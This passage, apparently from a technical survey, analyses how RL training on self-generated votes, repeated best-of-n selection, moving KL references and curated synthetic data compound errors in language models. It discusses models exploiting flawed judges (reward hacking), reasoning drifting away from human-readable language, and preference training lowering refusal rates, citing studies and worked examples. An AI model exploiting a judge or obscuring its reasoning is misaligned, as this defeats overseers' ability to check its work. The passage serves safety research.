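The problem's own push shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem comes up less often. The shared push doesn't shrink, because every problem contributes to it. If half the problems lean each way, the shared push starts at zero, but any small imbalance grows while the problems are undecided (+ between 21% and 79%). With more problems, each takes longer to settle on its own, so the imbalance has more time to grow and eventually pulls them all to the same side.

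In Ding's simulations, collapse starts at about

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\ln[F^*/F(a)]},$$

where $a$ is the size of each problem's initial log-odds and $F^*\approx0.096$ is the largest possible push. Suppose every problem starts with its leading answer at 62%. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the threshold is about 500 problems, and if $\lambda$ is 0.2, it is about 130. If the leading answers all start above 79%, this model never collapses.

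A small Transformer behaved much as the theory predicts. It didn't collapse when Ding removed the shared direction, and collapsed when he put it back. But nobody can yet use the theory to find a safe number of problems for a real model. Even for the small Transformer, the theory's forecasts ranked runs by risk but were no more accurate than predicting that every run would collapse.

### Correct answers that disappear early

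A model can stop giving the correct answer to a particular question long before it collapses as a whole. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems in three models. During training, the models got worse at 21.6% of problems, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Average accuracy rose mostly because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve.

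Correct answers lose votes early in training. Among the problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct eventually got wrong on MATH-500, the correct answer received about 58% of votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. Problems that got worse rarely recovered. Once the correct answer stops appearing in the samples, training can no longer reward it.

The damage varied by model. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems got worse for the Llama model but only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of the benchmark. Lin and colleagues describe the Llama losses as irreversible and say that average accuracy hid them. That average rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but it couldn't have ended above 46.2% if 53.8% of problems had gone from right to wrong. Many of these problems must have got only partly worse, or the losses and the average accuracy must have been measured at different points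 in training.

Chance plays a large part in which answer wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied multiple-choice questions on which two answers start close together. A few lucky groups can put either one ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. In the simplest version of their theory, where each answer has its own parameter, the runner-up wins with probability

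$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

Here $\zeta_0$ is the leader's initial advantage in log-probability, $\eta$ is the step size, $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If there is an exact tie, either answer is equally likely to win. Smaller steps average out more of the noise and so favour the initial leader, whether or not it is right.

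In a real network, updates to the other answers also shift the balance between the two leading answers. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and used them to forecast which answers would win. Their forecasts were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. They counted a question as decided when one answer reached 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of 1,792 decided questions.

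Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Early in training, the majority answer to a question often changes from one step to the next. These changes stop as the model settles on one answer, before accuracy falls. Their method, TTRL-Guard, lowers the reward while the vote is unstable, gives common minority answers a small reward, and often skips questions that were once contested but now look settled. It cut the share of problems that got worse on the Llama model from 60.2% to 28.0%. But votes can also become stable because the model has settled on the right answer, and the method can't distinguish these cases with certainty.

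### How much exploration prevents collapse

Developers often try to preserve minority answers with exploration, meaning any extra term that keeps the policy spread over many answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how strong exploration has to be and find three ranges. If it is too weak, only collapsed policies are stable, and if it is too strong, only spread-out ones are. In between, whether the policy collapses depends on where it starts.

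Suppose training rewards an answer by the probability that another sample agrees with it, and also pulls the policy towards giving each of ten possible answers equally often. The policy always collapses if the pull's weight is below 0.1 and always becomes uniform if it is above 0.28. Raising the sampling temperature, another common remedy, changes only how fast the policy collapses.

A more practical form of exploration is a bonus for rare answers. In a group of $G$ samples, an answer that appears $N$ times gets a bonus of $c\log(G/N)$. Suppose the policy has nearly collapsed, so that $G-1$ samples agree and one differs. The odd one out gets only its bonus, $c\log G$, while each of the others gets 1 for matching the majority plus a tiny bonus. The difference is

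$$c\log G-\left(1+c\log\frac{G}{G-1}\right)=c\log(G-1)-1.$$

The rare answer therefore becomes more likely only if $c$ is greater than $1/\log(G-1)$. This assumes the developer adds the bonus to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the developer adds it afterwards, the division magnifies the vote but not the bonus, so the bonus has to be much larger. The table shows the smallest value of $c$ that keeps a spread-out policy from collapsing when the model can write any answer.

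| Samples per group | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus added before the division | 0.514 | 0.369 | 0.291 | 0.241 |
| Bonus added after the division | 1.375 | 0.938 | 0.705 | 0.565 |

Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 maths problems, chosen so that the model's leading answer was wrong on half. With groups of eight and no bonus, 66% to 79% of the initially undecided problems collapsed onto one answer within 200 steps. Adding a bonus with $c=0.6$ before the division cut this to at most 2%. Adding the same bonus after the division had almost no effect, as the table predicts.

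Preventing collapse made single answers less accurate:

| | Untrained | Votes only | Votes and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 answers correct | not reported | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy when a separate model picks the best of 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus removed nearly all the gain in single-answer accuracy but kept more correct answers among the samples. That should help a separate model choose between them, yet that model did best when choosing from the untrained model's answers. At least on these deliberately difficult problems, a developer with a good selector would have done better not to train on votes.

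Exploration that treats all answers alike also can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a single question in isolation, such exploration preserves the order of the answers' probabilities. To move the right answer ahead of a more popular wrong one, training needs a signal that distinguishes them.

### What the remedies add from outside

Most remedies for collapse change how votes become labels without adding information about which answers are right. The simplest takes all the votes before training starts. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model label every problem once, then trained on those labels. Training stayed stable and did about as well as it had with fresh votes. A policy that gives every problem the same answer no longer scores well, because the labels don't change to match it, but wrong labels also stay wrong throughout training. Wilson and colleagues,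 however, found that although labels from the starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, the resulting update contained much less of the update that true answers would give.

A compromise is to take labels from a copy of the model that changes slowly. *M-GRPO* pools votes from the policy and from such a copy, which moves a small fraction of the way towards the policy after each step. At 1% per step, the copy takes about 69 steps to close half of a gap. This pooling and a filter that discards unusually confident answers kept accuracy on MATH500 at 79.75% to the end of training, compared with 47.5% for ordinary voting. But the copy eventually follows the policy, so it slows drift without setting a fixed standard.

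*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also tests a slow copy, along with a method that uses two wordings of each question. The majority answer to one wording becomes the label for the other. This adds the outside information that both wordings should have the same answer. It can expose answers that depend on the wording, but a misconception may lead to the same wrong answer both times. Rewording also makes it harder for a policy to learn to give one answer to everything, but a policy that did so would still get full marks.

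The results are mixed. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the version with two wordings scored 93.7% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 89.8% for ordinary voting and 87.3% for true answers. On AIME 2024, all three versions of the method scored between 13.3% and 15.1%, below ordinary voting (15.8%) and true answers (17.2%).

*RESTRAIN* (2025) adds no outside information. It trains on every answer in the group as a possible label, weighted by its share of the vote, so a narrow majority doesn't get all the weight. If even the largest share is too small, it gives every sample the same negative advantage. Because this penalises split votes rather than guessing in general, it makes split votes less likely over many groups and so still favours agreement. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority as correct only if it passes a strict test, and also uses negative labels to rule answers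 out. This avoids weak majorities, but the model can still be rewarded for a mistake it makes confidently.

RLER, the method in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), averages the votes of several policies, not just the one in training, so the others can outvote a mistake that only one makes. This helps more when the policies differ more. Policies that learned from similar data may share misconceptions, which averaging won't remove.

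An outside check can reject an answer even when every sample agrees on it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to verify answers, so that a less common answer that passes can be chosen over a more common wrong one. This works only for questions that a tool can check, and the result is only as reliable as the check.

A few correct answers also help, even if training never uses them as rewards. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on their other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so stopping there kept most of the gains and avoided the collapse.

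## How selection adds up over many rounds

Over many rounds, a fixed judge can push a policy much further than one round of training would suggest, because each round selects from answers that earlier rounds already favored. The effect is easiest to calculate for best-of-$n$. Suppose each round trains the model to give each answer exactly as often as that answer would win a best-of-$n$ selection among samples from the previous round's model.

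Let $F(s)$ be the probability that one of the starting model's answers scores at most $s$. The best of $n$ answers scores at most $s$ only if all $n$ of them do, which has probability $F(s)^n$. Every further round raises this to the power $n$ again, so after $T$ rounds

$$F_T(s)=\big(F_{T-1}(s)\big)^n=F(s)^{n^T}.$$

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues point out in *BOND* (2024) that $T$ rounds of best-of-$n$ selection are the same as choosing once among $n^T$ answers from the starting model. Five rounds of best-of-four therefore select as strongly as one choice among $4^5=1{,}024$ answers, although the judge never compares more than four at a time.

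The usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-$n$ and the starting model is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, show that this is only an upper bound, though it is accurate if the model rarely writes the same answer twice. The formula gives 0.64 nats for one round of best-of-four and 5.93 nats for five rounds.

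### What happens to a judge's errors

Suppose the judge ranks answers correctly, except that one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers is worthless but gets the top score by exploiting a flaw in the judge. Such an answer then wins whenever the group contains one.

| Rounds | Same as the best of | KL divergence from the start (nats) | Half of the answers come from the starting model's top | Worthless answers |
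|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 16% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 4.2% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 1.1% | 0.64% |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 0.27% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.07% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 7.32 | 0.02% | 34% |
| 7 | 16,384 | 8.70 | 0.004% | 81% |

As long as worthless answers are rare, each round makes them about four times as common. A developer who read 100 answers after the third round would have a slightly better than even chance of finding no worthless ones, but after the seventh round most answers are worthless.

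Small errors spread over all the answers do much less damage. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each answer's score. The average answer is 0.92 better than before training after one round, and 2.9 better after five. The judge overstates the quality by 0.23 after one round and by 0.73 after five, but the policy keeps improving. The size of the judge's rare errors therefore matters most, and it is hard to infer from the judge's average accuracy.

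### A safety bound that weakens every round

No answer can become more than $n$ times as likely in one round of best-of-$n$, because it can be selected only if the model writes it at least once in $n$ attempts. Such a limit also limits harm. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which she proposed in 2016 as an alternative to systems that always take the highest-rated action, has this kind of limit. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people would probably take, ranks them by estimated usefulness, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

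Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the limit as $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$, where $D(a)$ is the trusted distribution's probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c].$$

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore has an expected cost of at most ten times the trusted distribution's. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, adds that quantilizing is the best strategy with the same cost guarantee.

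The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution staying the same. If each round's output becomes the next round's base, the system repeatedly takes the top fraction $q$ of what remains, and the bound weakens to $(1/q)^T$ after $T$ rounds. Suppose one trusted answer in 10,000 is harmful, and each harmful answer does the same amount of harm. With $q=1/4$, at most 4 in 10,000 are harmful after one round, but the bound allows 1,024 in 10,000 after five. After seven rounds, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. The harmful share would reach the five-round bound if the system ranked the harmful answers highest, because they would all be in the top 1/1,024 that remains.

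Carey tested quantilizers on three control tasks in which the stated reward left out part of what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forwards, but the reward measured how far it leaned. Agents that maximized the stated reward did badly at the real task in all three, and the quantilizers did better. But agents that imitated all the demonstrations, with no selection, did somewhat better than the quantilizers on two of the tasks. A quantilizer, with $q=0.01$, clearly beat imitation only on the hopping task. So limiting selection can prevent the worst results and still do no better than imitation without selection.

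### Measuring the penalty from the original model or from the last one

The KL penalty raises the same question about what stays fixed. As with majority votes, training to the optimum with a penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the judge's score, and then rescales. If the reference is always the original model $\pi_0$, the result is the same in every round, and repeating the training changes nothing. If the reference is the previous round's model, the multiplications build up, and after $T$ rounds

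$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{T r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is what a penalty measured from the original model would give if its weight were only $\beta/T$.

Suppose a model can give two answers, one of them flawed, and the original model gives the flawed one 1% of the time. The judge mistakenly scores the flawed answer one point higher, and $\beta=1$.

| Round | Flawed answers, fixed reference | Flawed answers, moving reference | Moving reference: KL divergence from the last round | Moving reference: KL divergence from the original |
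|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 17% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2.7% | 36% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2.7% | 60% | 0.12 | 2.09 |

With the moving reference, each round's change looks small, and only the last column shows how much the model has changed in total. Neither reference corrects the judge's mistake, but the fixed one stops the mistake from growing.

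### Moving references in practice

Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately move the reference model during training. Their method, J-BOND, trains a policy to imitate the better of two answers from the reference model, and moves that model 2% of the way towards the policy at every step. It also penalizes any policy answer that scores below both reference answers. The comparison therefore gets harder as the policy improves, but it never includes a minimum standard. DeepMind used J-BOND to fine-tune several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

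In a test on summarizing text, policies that imitated the best of 4, 8 or 16 answers from a fixed reference soon stopped improving. With a moving reference, the reward kept rising, and reaching a given reward took about as much KL divergence as with a fixed one. Repeated selection was therefore no less efficient than one large selection, but it has no built-in stopping point. Sessa and colleagues consider it an advantage that developers needn't commit to a level of regularization, though the length of training then determines how much selection takes place.

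The main argument for moving the reference is that a fixed one eventually holds back training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that training on verifiable rewards tends to stall after a few hundred steps, when the penalty for moving away from the reference outweighs the reward. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA therefore replaced the reference several times with a recent copy of the policy while training a small reasoning model. By the end of the first stage, training was unstable and validation scores were falling. The scores rose again after a reset with the same settings. Over the whole run, the model gained 14.7% on maths, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

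NVIDIA's judges were mostly programs that checked answers, which gave a drifting policy less to exploit than a learned judge would. The researchers also used scores on a validation set to decide when to reset. This gave them an outside check that the moving reference didn't provide. But part of the validation set came from the benchmarks they used for the final results, so the reported gains may be slightly too high.

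Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, name GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the open models whose developers dropped the penalty. They understand why developers do this with rule-based rewards, since the penalty slows training and may not improve results, but warn that dropping it makes exploitation more likely when the judge is a learned model.

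They also found that periodic resets improved a model trained on human preferences for summaries, although in theory a moving reference permits more exploitation. They attribute the improvement to resets leading training to flatter regions, where a small change in the policy barely changes the reward and the reward model is more accurate. Their method replaces the penalty with a direct preference for such regions. They acknowledge that it can't help if the reward model is wrong about a broad range of similar answers, because the reward is flat there too.

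Even a reference only one step old can be useful. In experiments that trained models from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used a GRPO penalty for moving away from the policy that had written the latest answers. Without the penalty, training on rare, end-of-task rewards collapsed and the error rate rose. Like clipping, the penalty steadied each update but did not limit how far the model could move over many updates.

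### Repeating human feedback

Developers can also repeat the whole process of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. In each round, people compare answers from the latest policy, so the reward model can learn to correct the errors that the policy has begun to exploit.

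Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. A much larger reward model took the place of people, labelling the comparisons and measuring true quality. A small reward model learned from those labels, and the policy trained on the small model's scores.

In the first round, the policy's true quality fell sharply once it was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, eventually dropping below zero on the larger model's scale. Best-of-n would need around $10^{87}$ samples to move that far, so training can reach policies that sampling never would. In later rounds, true quality stayed positive even at such distances, provided that each round started from the original model. Results were best when the reward model was also trained on the comparisons from all the rounds so far. Most of the improvement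 came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimization remained after the fourth.

Continuing from the previous round's policy worked much worse. The policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average true quality didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round from a blend of earlier policies improved quality steadily on average, but the runs that had gone most wrong didn't recover.

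These results fit the arithmetic of repeated selection. Restarting the policy from the original model each round keeps what the judge has learned but discards the policy's accumulated exploits, along with its real progress. The experiments used small models and a reward model in place of people, so the distances and the number of useful rounds may be quite different for a large model with human raters.

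### Limiting drift also limits reward

Keeping a policy close to a fixed reference has a drawback even if the judge makes no mistakes. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves this for models that write out their reasoning and are rewarded only for a correct final answer. Sullivan and Koller were concerned that this reasoning may stop resembling ordinary language, which would make it hard for people to check what a model is doing.

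They define language drift as the average KL divergence of the model $\pi$ from a fixed distribution of human language, $P$:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

According to the theorem, for every limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. The proof uses the fact that the best possible policy always gives the most likely correct answer, while human language gives every other answer some probability. As the policy's probability of giving those other answers goes to zero, the divergence goes to infinity.

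How much this matters depends on how steep the trade-off is, which Sullivan and Koller leave open. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time, and count only the drift in the final answer. A model that is right 99% of the time then needs a drift of only 0.14 nats, and one that is right 99.9% of the time needs only 0.37. If people get the problem right only 1% of the time, a model that is right 99% of the time needs 4.5 nats. The theorem therefore matters more for problems that people can't yet solve.

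These examples also show that the drift needn't be in the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, but argue that if a model writes the kind of reasoning that leads people to a wrong answer and then gives the right answer, the meaning of its words must have changed. Even so, their conclusion that developers "must accept increasing degrees of language drift" to make further progress goes beyond the proof, and they haven't yet tested the theorem experimentally.

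To test whether reinforcement learning causes more drift than imitating written solutions, researchers trained three small models on school maths problems both ways. Other models then read part of the reasoning and guessed the final answer. The Llama and Gemma models' reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, but there was almost no difference for Qwen. Qwen could often solve the problems already and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, so it had less need for new ways of reasoning.

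The theorem also assumes that a higher reward is really better. If the judge is flawed, some of the reward lost to a limit on drift would have come from exploiting the judge, and losing that part would do no harm.

### When people choose the training data

Selection can also build up without anyone planning it. People publish the outputs they like best, and developers then train new models on what they find online. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the example of image generators that offer four pictures and let the user pick one.

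In one theoretical setup, a user sees $K$ samples and picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is how much people like it. The next model trains only on the picks. If $K$ is very large, each round multiplies the probability of a sample by $e^{r}$ and rescales, so $t$ rounds have the same result as RLHF with a penalty of weight $1/t$. The average reward rises towards the highest level the first model could reach, and the variance of the reward falls to zero. Training never uses the reward or the rejected samples, but it still ends up optimizing people's preferences.

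Reference data can stop this process. Suppose each round trains on $\lambda$ picked samples for every sample from a fixed reference, which can be real data or the first model's output. No sample becomes more than $K$ times as likely through picking, and it follows that no sample can ever be more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda(K-1)}$$

times as likely as in the reference, provided that $\lambda<1/(K-1)$. With four samples to choose from and one picked sample for every five reference samples, the limit is 2.5. By the same reasoning as for quantilizers, the expected cost then stays within 2.5 times that of the reference after any number of rounds. Five rounds of best-of-four without reference data would allow a factor of 1,024.

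The condition is demanding because picked samples must make up less than $1/K$ of the training data. With four samples per pick, more than three quarters of the data must come from the reference. Less reference data may still help in practice. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image model ten times on the pictures that a classifier was most confident about. Some kinds of object became much more common than others, although the reward didn't explicitly favor any kind. When two thirds of the training data were real pictures, the proportions stayed roughly even and the reward still rose. The theorem would cover that mixture only if each pick were between two pictures.

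Later papers use less idealized models of how people choose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people come to prefer what they see often. Without reference data, whichever item has an early advantage eventually takes over, much as a leading answer does under majority voting. The system settles into the same state wherever it starts if there is enough reference data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data isn't enough to protect the model from people who deliberately pick misleading samples.

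### Model collapse and keeping real data

Models can also deteriorate when they train on their own output without any selection. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made this effect, called model collapse, widely known. Each generation learns from a finite sample of the last one's output and loses some of the rare outputs. If an answer has a probability of 1% and the next model trains on 100 samples, the answer has a 37% chance of not appearing in them. A model that learns only from samples without the answer can't recover it.

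Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that collapse happens because each generation discards the earlier data, and that models can avoid it by keeping the real data and adding the synthetic data to it. A simple case shows why. Suppose a "model" is only an estimate of an average, and each generation draws $N$ numbers, with variance $\sigma^2$, from the last one. If each generation uses only the newest numbers, it adds an error with variance $\sigma^2/N$, so after ten generations the total is ten times as large as after one. If it keeps all earlier numbers, the newest batch is only $1/t$ of the data in generation $t$, and the total is

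$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Big(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots\Big)<1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{N},$$

no matter how many generations there are.

This works because random errors partly cancel, whereas selection pushes every generation in the same direction. Suppose the first batch is real and selection shifts the average of each later batch by $b$. If each generation uses only the newest batch, the total shift is $9b$ after ten generations and $99b$ after 100. If it keeps all the data, the shift is $1.9b$ after ten and $4.2b$ after 100. That is far slower, but there is no upper limit, because the real data becomes an ever smaller share of the total. If half of each generation's data is real, the shift never exceeds $b$. Keeping the old data is therefore enough against random errors, but a steady push from a judge calls for a constant share of reference data. (In Ferbach and colleagues' model, the push gets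 weaker as the samples become more alike, so this example probably overstates the later shifts.)

The alternative to using real data is to check the synthetic data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a simple statistical model retrained on its own output after filtering by a verifier. Filtering can improve the model at first, depending on the verifier's bias and strictness and the amount of data. In the long run, according to *Grounded Scaling* (2026), the model converges on whatever the verifier accepts, so the verifier mostly changes what the model collapses to rather than preventing collapse. If the verifier differs from the truth by a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ and rewards are at most $C$ in absolute value, the loss of reward is at most $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. With $C=1$, a divergence of 0.02 nats could reduce reward by up to 0.2. Developers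 can estimate $\varepsilon$ by testing the verifier on difficult examples held out of training.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that training only on a model's own output leads to deterioration, but that no practical system has to work that way. The minimum amount of outside information needed is still unknown. Ferbach and colleagues' condition gives an amount that is sufficient in an idealized model, and their experiment stayed stable with less.

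## Safety when every sample may be unacceptable

The best of eight mediocre summaries may still be worth using, because quality usually comes in degrees. But safety often has a minimum level, and if all eight answers to a question explain how to poison someone, even the least harmful is unacceptable.

### A group with no safe answer

Suppose a user asks for a message that will trick people into revealing their bank passwords. A fixed judge scores each answer's safety from 0 to 10, and the developer considers 8 the lowest acceptable score. The table shows the advantages of four unsafe answers, and what changes when the group also contains a refusal. It omits the division by the standard deviation.

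| Answer | Safety score | Advantage from scores | Same, with a refusal | Advantage from win rates | Same, with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing message | 1 | −2 | −3.4 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Clumsy message | 2 | −1 | −2.4 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| Outline of a message | 3 | 0 | −1.4 | +0.17 | 0 |
| Outline with a warning | 6 | +3 | +1.6 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Refusal | 10 | – | +5.6 | – | +0.50 |

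When the group contains no refusal, training makes the outline with a warning more likely, and win rates also reinforce the plain outline. When the group contains a refusal, the refusal gets the largest advantage, but the outline with a warning still gets a positive one. A threshold like the one Garg and colleagues propose, set here at 8, would give that outline −2 in either case.

If the judge's scores are absolute, the policy should eventually learn to refuse, because refusals earn the highest reward. But this can take a long time if the policy rarely refuses at first. Suppose it refuses once in 1,000 samples and gives the four unsafe answers about equally often. In a simple policy with one parameter per answer, the expected push on an answer is its probability times its advantage. That is about 0.75 for the outline with a warning and 0.007 for the refusal, so training at first pushes the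 unsafe answer up about 100 times as strongly. Subtracting the group average doesn't cause this imbalance, since the expected update is the same without it. There is an 82% chance that 50 groups of four samples contain no refusal.

When every answer in a group is unsafe, pass/fail safety scores by themselves don't reinforce any of them. But developers usually reward helpfulness too, and helpfulness alone then determines the advantages, as length did in the earlier examples. Training would reinforce the convincing message, the most harmful of the four. To prevent this, developers can use a separate cost model for safety or let the judge reject the whole group.

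If refusals are rewarded, a policy can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) therefore uses benign requests for half of its 26,000 training prompts. A separate judge model labels whether each request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

### What clinicians prefer and what they consider safe

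People who compare two answers can also choose the better of two unsafe ones. To look for this in medicine, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 blinded comparisons in which at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries judged answers from 13 language models. Clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, where a negative score means the answer could mislead or do harm.

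For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers had complete ratings of both answers from the clinician who chose between them. Here is how the preferred answer scored against the rejected one:

| Criterion | Preferred answer worse | Equal | Preferred answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
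| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

Elhassan and colleagues call preference a poor proxy for safety and point out that in 46.0% of votes the preferred answer was no safer. In most of those votes, though, the two answers tied on safety, and a clinician can reasonably choose the clearer of two equally safe answers. Clinicians rarely preferred an answer they had rated less safe. Harmlessness and accuracy predicted their votes almost as well as length, clarity and completeness did.

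A tie can also mean that both answers are equally unsafe, which is a more serious problem. On questions about heart traces (ECGs), 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy. If failures were independent, both answers would be unacceptable in about 81% of pairs, and each vote would still produce a winner. In reproductive health, where 3.6% of answers failed, both would be unacceptable in about one pair in 800.

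The harmlessness failure rate was about 15 percentage points higher for long case descriptions than for short ones, but the models hardly ever declined to answer either kind. A developer who trained on comparisons of their answers would therefore have few examples of a model declining when it should.

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 5.0% for third-place DeepSeek-Chat. Across the 12 models in the paper's main table, preference rank and harmlessness failure rate are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.06. The paper reports a correlation of −0.64, which doesn't match the table. The models weren't all tested on the same cases, so the cases may account for some of the differences in failure rates.

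To include safety in the leaderboard, Elhassan and colleagues reversed every vote in which the clinician had rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the Bradley–Terry scores. Several of the more cautious models moved up and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down, even though the rule would change at most 6.1% of votes in the 5,168 fully rated comparisons. The new ranking is still relative, and a model can top it by being slightly less dangerous than the others, so the researchers also recommend reporting failure rates directly.

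### How both answers can become less likely

Training on pairs can reduce safety even when both answers are acceptable. The DPO loss depends only on how much more likely the chosen answer has become relative to the rejected one, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely.

Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request with refusal A 40% of the time, refusal B 40% of the time and a harmful answer 20% of the time. A reward model gives A a slightly higher score than B, so A becomes the chosen answer and B the rejected one. The two outcomes below have the same loss because A is ten times as likely as B in both.

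| | Refusal A | Refusal B | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Intended outcome | 72.7% | 7.3% | 20% |
| Equally good outcome by the DPO loss | 30% | 3% | 67% |

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains why training may lead to the harmful outcome. A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying the word's vector with a vector for the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels most of what the two words have in common, so the remaining direction may have little to do with disagreement.

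For example, suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". Subtracting the "Never" vector from the "No" vector gives (0, −1). Moving the internal state one unit in that direction leaves the score for "No" unchanged, lowers the score for "Never" by 1 and raises the score for "Yes" by 1.

| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% |
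| After one unit | 49% | 6% | 45% |
| After two units | 29% | 1% | 70% |

This also happens in real models. Razin and colleagues trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", using a single prompt in each run. Averaged over ten runs with different prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" became much more likely. The shift can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", most of the lost probability went to other ways of writing "yes".

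The next experiment tried to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other answers, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. The models already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of prompts. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on new prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety doesn't explain the drops.

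The researchers also trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both cases, as they had on the full data. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices mattered little. The damage therefore came from training the model to prefer one answer over another of the same kind.

Their remedy is to remove pairs whose answers look too similar to the model. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, the similarity score is

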